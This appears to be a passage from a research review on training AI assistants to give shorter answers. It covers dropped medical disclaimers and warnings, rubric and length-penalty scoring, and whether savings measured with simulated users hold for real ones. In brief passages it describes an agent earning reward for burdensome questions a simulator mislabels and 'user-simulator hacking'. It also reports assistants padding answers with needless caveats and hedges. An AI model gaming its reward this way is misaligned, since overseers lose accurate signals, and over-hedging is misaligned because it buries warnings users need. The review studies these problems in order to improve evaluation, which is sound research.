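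*Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a way to shorten answers without training, by limiting the tokens a model may generate. An automatic judge found requested information missing from 22.9% of the method's replies and 12.6% of ordinary ones, but its ratings agreed poorly with people's. A manual check found none of 24 replies incomplete, compared with 16 of 24 when the method's safeguards were removed. A length limit may therefore do little harm if safeguards protect the content.

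### Missing disclaimers and missing advice

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in AI models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from several companies 500 medical questions, three times each, and searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

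| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The paper also reports that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but its rates for individual 2025 models average about 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays.

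This decline in disclaimers may have nothing to do with brevity. Sharma and colleagues didn't ask for short answers, and they couldn't tell which changes in training or design had removed the disclaimers. The loss may also matter less than it seems. They didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is often more useful than a statement that the model isn't a doctor. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers also weren't well placed, appearing in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a specific warning can be vital.

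Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured omissions with more serious consequences. They adapted 100 cases from real requests primary care physicians had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or telling the patient when to seek help. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

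The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, so the true share of missing actions may be lower. Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations improved general-purpose models but made specialized clinical tools worse. The study found these omissions without training any model to be brief or penalizing length.

### Training for brevity

There is little evidence on trained penalties. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten models' reasoning, notes that researchers often overlook the effects on trustworthiness. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the closest evidence. It compares models before and after several kinds of shortening, partly with questions that a truthful model should admit it can't answer from the accompanying text.

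| Original model | Method of shortening | Average tokens | Share of unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Trained to control reasoning length (L1) | 1,125 → 395 | 51.0% → 34.6% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Told "Be concise" | 1,125 → 1,032 | 51.0% → 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | Trained to control reasoning depth (Thinkless) | 487 → 691 | 53.2% → 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Trained to prefer answers that were both shorter and better | 373 → 231 | 60.2% → 63.4% |
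| Qwen3-8B | Trained to control reasoning length (L1) | 523 → 373 | 75.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Told "Be concise" | 523 → 518 | 75.8% → 73.4% |

Truthfulness evidently depends on the kind of training and the original model as well as on length. The model in the first row became much less truthful as its answers got shorter, but Thinkless lost about as much truthfulness even though its output on these questions grew longer. The 7-billion-parameter model became more truthful with 38% fewer tokens. Small models may also be more vulnerable, since both large losses occurred at 1.5 billion parameters.

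These methods mainly shorten reasoning that users never read, so they don't show what happens to caveats when a designer charges for visible text. A researcher could test this by comparing copies of an assistant trained with and without the charge, as described earlier, and counting how many needed warnings each copy includes in its answers.

Models may already hedge so little that a charge would have little hedging to remove. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models favored decisive answers over expressions of uncertainty. In one, models reported an average confidence of 94% however good their explanations were.

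### When caveats get in the way

Many caveats are unnecessary. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested models on messages that call for short replies and found that many of them padded their answers. For example, when a message contained too little information to act on, models often offered generic help instead of asking what the user wanted.

Hedging everything can also make an answer worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested the kind of instruction a company's legal department could request, which was to avoid definite claims and use words such as "may" and "might". The instruction made two models' answers about 26% worse by the paper's measure. If an answer hedges the boiling point of water as heavily as a doubtful diagnosis, the reader can't tell which statement to check.

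Padding can also make readers miss a needed warning. Suppose 80% of readers notice the bleach warning when it stands alone, but only 30% notice it among five routine cautions about gloves, ventilation and testing a small patch first. Adding those cautions removes more than half of the warning's benefit. A token charge that trained the assistant to leave out only the padding would make the answer safer as well as shorter.

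Even expert readers don't use all the good advice they receive. In a randomized study, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 physicians to write treatment plans, with GPT-5.4 available for some of the cases. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them. If they had included them all, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's answers. The study didn't vary the length of the advice, so it can't show whether the physicians overlooked these recommendations or decided against them.

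OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, supports caveats that help users decide. Its ways to limit the harm from errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make informed decisions (OpenAI, 2025). An earlier version made expressing uncertainty a "guideline", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Guidelines are the defaults that users and developers can most easily override, so a request for brevity might well override this one.

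### Would it change what this user does?

A simple test for a caveat is whether it would change what this user does, for example by leading them to stop, check a figure or choose another option. The table applies the test to two answers. One gives an ibuprofen dose to a user who has mentioned taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The other gives a command for discarding the latest saved version of a program to a user who has mentioned unsaved changes.

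| Answer | Possible caveat | Would it change what this user does? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen dose | "Taking this with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, so speak to your doctor or pharmacist first." | Yes. The user will probably ask before taking it. |
| Ibuprofen dose | "I'm an AI, not a doctor." | Probably not. The user already knows this. |
| Discard command | "This will also delete your unsaved changes." | Yes. The user can save them first. |
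| Discard command | "Results may vary depending on your setup." | No. It doesn't tell the user what to check. |

A warning that one person needs may be unnecessary for another. A student who asks what class of drug ibuprofen belongs to doesn't need a warning about taking it with warfarin. A false premise usually does need correcting, because the user would otherwise act on it or repeat it.

The assistant often doesn't know enough about the user to be sure whether a caveat would change their decision. It then has to weigh the chance that it would, and the benefit if it did, against the time all users would spend reading it. The bleach warning is clearly worth including, even though it makes no difference to 19,999 readers in 20,000. Starting a caveat with its condition ("If you take a blood thinner, ...") lets most readers skip the rest of the sentence.

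The test doesn't cover everything a user might want to know. For example, someone may want an honest estimate of a treatment's chance of working even if they would choose it anyway. A designer who values informing people for its own sake would need to reward such statements separately.

### Leaving warnings out of the charge

The most direct protection is to exempt certain kinds of content from the token charge. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Code, its coding agent, but through the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) rather than a training reward. In August 2026, it added a Concise style that puts the result first and leaves out preambles and narration (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Output styles* documentation, the style keeps the complete content of error reports, security warnings and confirmations for destructive actions.

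When the training reward is computed, a second model could label the exempt sentences and subtract their tokens from the count. The 40-token bleach warning would then neither lower nor raise the reward, so the exemption removes the pressure to drop a warning but doesn't teach the assistant to add a missing one.

The exemption also creates a loophole, because an assistant could avoid the token penalty by phrasing ordinary advice as a warning. A designer could limit this by exempting only the first 60 tokens of warnings, or only warnings that the labeling model predicts will change the user's decision. Labels should be fairly reliable for warnings about deleting files or exposing a password. They will be less reliable for caveats about a doubtful date in a history essay, where the need for a caveat depends on how the user will use the date.

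A second model can also check finished answers. Shin gave a critic the original scan description and a report that had left out the dangerous finding, and asked it to identify serious omissions. The critic restored the finding in all 24 cases. On 24 scans with no dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts, none of which involved an invented acute condition. At that rate, if 1% of scans had a dangerous finding, the critic would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one. Showing them all to the user would pad the answers again.

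### Rewarding specific content

A designer can award points for a warning rather than merely not penalizing it. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, does this with a rubric for each request. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The score is the total earned divided by the sum of the positive points available, clipped to between 0 and 1.

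A designer can combine such a rubric with a length charge. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, gives the adjustment for HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' requests:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

The bleach warning is about 200 characters long, so it lowers the adjusted score by 0.006. If the rubric has 50 positive points and awards 5 for this warning, including it adds 0.10, about 17 times the length penalty. A routine caution that the rubric doesn't mention only lowers the score. The same report uses a length penalty 2.7 times as high for HealthBench Hard, but the warning would still add much more to the score than it takes away.

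*MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system tested on HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters scored lowest, averaging 0.47, because they dropped content the rubrics required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. When the developers told the system to write less, average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score rose slightly, from 0.617 to 0.627. If those scores include the length adjustment, the reduction in length alone added 0.047, so the score for content must have fallen by about 0.036.

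Some omissions are too serious to trade against brevity. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a safety gate that gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, whatever its length. A designer could treat a missing vital warning as such an error, so that saving tokens could not make up for it.

Rubrics protect only the content that their writers thought to include. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), models omitted 33.4% of the decisions needed during the initial work-up and got only 0.3% wrong. A score that deducted points only for false statements would have missed almost all of these failures. When the models assessed how far a cancer had spread, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong, so extra criteria for completeness would have helped much less.

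### Scoring the user's next decision

A reward could also depend on what the user does after reading the answer. A simulated user would be in a situation the assistant doesn't fully know about, such as having an ammonia cleaner already on the tiles, and would choose the next step from the answer alone. The assistant would lose reward if that step caused harm. Nobody would have to specify the right warning in advance, as they would with a rubric, but someone would still have to build the danger into the simulation.

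The designer can make rare harms common enough to learn from by including more users at risk and reducing the penalty in proportion. If the bleach warning prevents harm for one simulated user in ten instead of one in 20,000, a penalty of 2.5 keeps the warning's average value at 0.25. Training also needs requests where no warning is relevant, so that an assistant that always adds warnings loses reward for the extra tokens.

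The main weakness of using a language model to play the user is that it processes the whole message, so a warning in the ninth paragraph may work as well as one in the first. A designer could imitate skimming by showing the simulated user only part of a long answer. Training would then reward the assistant for putting the important warning first, but the designer would need data from real readers to know how much people skip.

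## Whether the savings hold for real users

Most of the savings described so far come from simulated conversations. CollabLLM and PPP also tested their trained assistants with real people. Neither paper included a copy trained without the efficiency term in those tests, so other parts of the reward may have produced the benefits they found.

### Writing documents with CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues hired 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person chose a topic, made notes and worked with one of three anonymous assistants. These were CollabLLM, its base model, and the base model with instructions to ask clarifying questions and reduce the user's reading and typing.

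People using CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than people using the base model and 15.6% less than people using the prompted version. Conversations averaged 28.4 minutes including breaks, so the saving over the base model was about three minutes. CollabLLM also raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and 56.9% of its users rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% for the base model.

Together, the two time savings imply that the prompted version took about 6% longer than the base model, although it had looked more efficient on the simulated document task.

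| | Assistant tokens with simulated users | Time with real users |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2,490 | – |
| Prompted version | 2,180 (12% fewer) | About 6% more |
| CollabLLM | 2,000 (20% fewer) | 10.4% less |

The token count would have led a designer to expect the prompted version to save time. The real users' tasks differed from those of the simulated users, who were trying to reproduce existing articles. But Wu and colleagues blame the lost time on unnecessary questions, and one worker complained that the prompted version kept asking the same ones. A repeated question adds few tokens, but the user still has to read it and type an answer again.

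The study can't show whether CollabLLM saves turns, because everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges. Someone who was happy with a draft after three had to find five more things to discuss. This rule may also have favored CollabLLM, because an assistant that asks questions gives the user something to respond to, while one that writes a full draft immediately leaves the user to think of changes. The base model's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, which is consistent with people running out of requests.

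The time savings are also uncertain. An even split would put 67 people in each group. If session times had a standard deviation of half their average, chance alone would typically make two groups' average times differ by about 9%, nearly as much as the saving over the base model.

### Fixing bugs with PPP

Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience to fix bugs with three anonymous coding agents: one trained with PPP, its base model, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each agent worked on the same 100 bugs, for a total of 300 sessions, about nine per participant. Each session began with a short, vague request, but the participant could see the full bug report and the correct fix.

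| | PPP | Base model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.79 |
| Bugs resolved | 71% | 70% | 85% |

PPP's agent resolved about as many bugs as its base model but got a clearly higher rating. Its rating almost matched GPT-5's, although it resolved 14 percentage points fewer bugs. Sun and colleagues conclude that people probably liked how the agent interacted more than how well it solved problems. PPP's agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants judged its number of questions about right in 79% of cases and often said the other two agents asked too few.

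Participants also saw more high-effort questions, and more low-effort ones, from PPP's agent than from the others. PPP's agent asked questions in nearly every session, so the higher counts don't show that its questions were harder on average. But high-effort questions had stayed negligible in training, where the simulated user assigned the effort labels. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this difference to a gap between simulated and real effort.

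One of their examples suggests how this gap can arise. A simulated user reports a confusing error when removing a column from a table. The agent can't reproduce the error, so it asks for the exact steps that caused it. The simulated user immediately lists three, including one that changes an internal setting, and the question counts as low-effort because the answer was in the hidden description. A real developer who saw the error last week might have to open the program again and retrace what they did.

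Questions the user can't answer can also take more effort than their label suggests. The simulated user says "I don't know", but a person may search for the answer before giving up. Some participants complained that the agent went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

These errors matter because PPP's largest penalty, 0.5 per question, applies only when the simulator labels a question high-effort. If it labels a burdensome question low-effort, the agent can earn a bonus for asking it. A designer could check the labels by having people answer a sample of the training questions and timing their answers. They would need to be people who had run into the bugs themselves, since someone reading from the bug report has nearly the same information as the simulator.

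### How the simulated user sets the measured cost

The measured savings depend heavily on how much the simulated user reveals. CollabLLM tells its simulator to "Minimize Effort" by making vague or incomplete requests early in the conversation. The instructions give the example of asking for "an essay on climate change" without specifying that it should be 500 words long, cover the last decade and include references.

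Suppose the assistant answers the vague request with a 500-word essay that doesn't suit the user, who then types ten words asking for the missing details. At the reading and typing speeds used earlier, the user spends about two minutes reading the essay and half a minute typing the correction. If the assistant asks for the details first, the user still types ten words but doesn't have to read that essay, which saves about two minutes. The same question would save nothing if the user had included the details in the original request, which takes about half a minute longer to type. An efficiency term therefore rewards asking when it is computed with the vague user and discourages it when computed with the detailed one.

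Wu and colleagues' study of real people doesn't show which kind of user is more common, because they told participants to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all in at once. This made participants behave more like the simulated user and kept them from avoiding the assistant's questions by writing a full request at the start. CollabLLM's advantage might shrink with people who can start with a full request.

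A method can help with one kind of simulated user and harm with another, so testing on only one kind can mislead a developer. In the tests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues' memory-guided review raised one model's reward by 11.7 points with guarded customers but lowered it by 2.5 points with more forthcoming ones.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents with users who vary in how much information they volunteer. A developer could report the savings at each level of disclosure, then use real conversations to estimate how common each level is. An average over a made-up mix of users would hide the uncertainty.

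### Simulators trained on real conversations

Suh and colleagues tested whether training with a more realistic simulator produces an assistant that people prefer. They trained two copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One copy talked with a language model that played a user by following CollabLLM's instructions, including the one to minimize effort. The other talked with a model trained on messages that real people had written to chatbots.

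Next, 283 people wrote documents while comparing two assistants side by side. Each conversation lasted at least five turns, and at each turn the participant chose the better reply and continued from it. The table counts ties as half a win.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with realistic simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
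| Trained with realistic simulator vs. trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same simulator played the user. With the realistic simulator as the user, the same training raised the score from 60.9 to 72.9, and with real people it made no detectable difference. The assistant had apparently learned to handle the role-player's clear and cooperative replies, which real users often don't give.

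Training with CollabLLM's instructions helped in Wu and colleagues' study but not in Suh and colleagues'. The two groups used different assistants and different models to simulate the user. Wu and colleagues also trained their assistant on document writing and rewarded it for interactivity, while Suh and colleagues trained theirs on general conversations and rewarded only helpfulness. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

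Suh and colleagues showed that a large gain with one simulator can fail to carry over to people. An efficiency term computed with that simulator could have the same problem. Their results don't show that savings in tokens or turns disappear with real users, because their reward had no efficiency term and they measured preferences rather than time or effort. An easy check is to measure the savings again with a simulator that wasn't used in training. In Suh and colleagues' tests, this revealed the role-player's weakness before any person used the assistant.

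Using a larger realistic simulator significantly improved results on a benchmark of real users' requests, but using a larger role-playing model did not. Giving the role-playing model varied personalities, such as impatience, helped, but it still fell short of the realistic simulator.

A simulator trained on real messages can still give misleading estimates of user effort and token use. Suh and colleagues' simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, so they made it retry whenever it did. Otherwise, the repeats would have added turns and typing that the assistant didn't cause. They also warn that training changes the assistant's replies, which can lead to conversations unlike any the simulator learned from. An efficiency term could cause this quickly if it made replies much shorter than those in the original data.

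### Simulators that rate each reply

A simulator could also estimate effort directly. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to evaluate each reply privately before writing the next message. The evaluation includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a label of criticism, praise or neither. In one example, the simulated user rates a reply 2 out of 5 because the assistant misunderstood the setup, but writes only "try something different". A reward based only on the visible message could miss how badly the reply failed.

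They tested the ratings on 909 conversations that real people had scored. Averaged over each conversation, the simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with people's scores, depending on model size. Models of the same sizes that were only told to act as users had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. The advantage was clearest for the two smaller models. Even the best correlation leaves most of the variation in people's scores unexplained.

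Naous and colleagues also used the ratings as the reward for training an assistant. The assistant satisfied 41.4% of the requirements on a benchmark, compared with 41.1% when a separate judge supplied the reward, a difference well within the variation between test runs. Training with the ratings took less than half as much computation because it didn't need the judge. They didn't test the assistant with people.

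These simulators rate satisfaction, but a designer could add effort to the private evaluation. Before each message, the simulator might estimate how many seconds the user spent reading, whether they had to look something up and whether they had already made the same correction. Training examples would be hard to find. Naous and colleagues had another language model infer users' evaluations from transcripts, but inferring effort the same way would involve guesswork, because a transcript doesn't show how long someone spent searching a filing cabinet. Recorded times from real sessions would be much better training data.

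The data would also have to match the intended use. In the general chatbot conversations that Naous and colleagues used, 14% of the evaluations recorded criticism of the assistant. They cite a study of coding agents by Baumann and colleagues in which users corrected or interrupted the agent 44% of the time. The two figures may not count exactly the same behavior, but a simulator trained on general chat could easily underestimate how often programmers correct an assistant.

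Using one model as both user and judge could also make user-simulator hacking easier, because the same phrasing may earn both a favorable reply and a high rating.

### Why ratings can't replace measured effort

The six ratings from real users that Imai and colleagues examined are an unreliable substitute for measuring users' effort, although ratings are simpler to collect. The table shows each rating's correlation with weighted token cost. These correlations should be negative if users penalized wasted effort.

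| Rating | Correlation with cost, adjusted for quality | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −0.24 | 184 |
| Quality of the result | −0.04 | 155 |
| Communication | −0.14 | 41 |
| Speed | −0.07 | 42 |
| Effectiveness | +0.13 | 42 |
| Confidence | +0.41 | 42 |

Only the correlations for satisfaction and confidence are statistically reliable, and they have opposite signs. Two studies of the same assistant could therefore reach different conclusions about its efficiency just because one measured satisfaction and the other measured confidence. With about 40 sessions, a true correlation of −0.2 would usually go undetected, so users may have rated sessions that took more effort slightly lower on some of the other measures too.

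The six ratings also hardly tracked the graded quality of the result, with no correlation above 0.14, although people who regraded some of the work largely agreed with the automatic grader.

Part of the mismatch may come from the token count rather than the ratings. Someone planning a holiday may enjoy reading 3,000 tokens about places to visit rather than find it a burden. When a rating and a token count disagree, a designer needs another measure, such as time, to tell which one is misleading. In Wu and colleagues' study, satisfaction rose while time fell, which makes the result more convincing than ratings alone would.

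### What a decisive field study would log

A decisive study would randomly assign people to one of two copies of an assistant, trained identically except for the efficiency term in the reward. Participants would use it for their own work, write requests however they liked and stop whenever they wanted. The researchers would need records of the whole job, including any work done outside the conversation.

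| What to log | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Time spent reading, typing and waiting | Whether fewer tokens or turns save time |
| Time taken to answer each question, and whether the user left to find something | Whether simulated effort labels are accurate |
| Corrections, repeated requests and abandoned conversations | Whether a short conversation was a success |
| Time spent checking, editing or redoing the result afterwards | Whether work moved to the user |
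| Files opened, tests run, questions asked and warnings given | Whether the assistant skipped something necessary |
| Hidden tokens | What the user's savings cost the operator |
| Ratings of effort and satisfaction | Whether users noticed a difference |

Keystroke logs would help separate typing from pasting, but they can't show whether a user who stopped typing was thinking or had taken a break. The researchers could occasionally ask, though each question interrupts the user. Time saved counts only if the answer is right, so they would also need experts to grade the finished work without knowing which assistant had helped.

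To check the simulator, the researchers could have it label the questions that real users received and compare those labels with the time people took to answer. They could also compare the savings predicted in simulation with those measured in the study. A designer can adjust the penalty if the simulator is consistently wrong in one direction, but a single adjustment won't work if its errors vary between kinds of task.

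The study should last several weeks, because people adapt. Users of an assistant that asks many questions may learn to put more detail in their first message, which would reduce the benefit of asking. Users of a terse assistant may check its answers at first and later stop, which would lower their measured effort but increase their risk.

It would also need many more people than the studies so far. If times again have a standard deviation of half their average, detecting a 10% saving with 80% probability takes about 400 people per assistant, each contributing one session. Detecting a rise in serious omissions from 2% to 4% of tasks takes about 1,100 people per assistant. For rarer failures, the researchers could add a separate set of tasks with known traps, such as a file the user must not overwrite, and count how often each assistant checks or warns the user.
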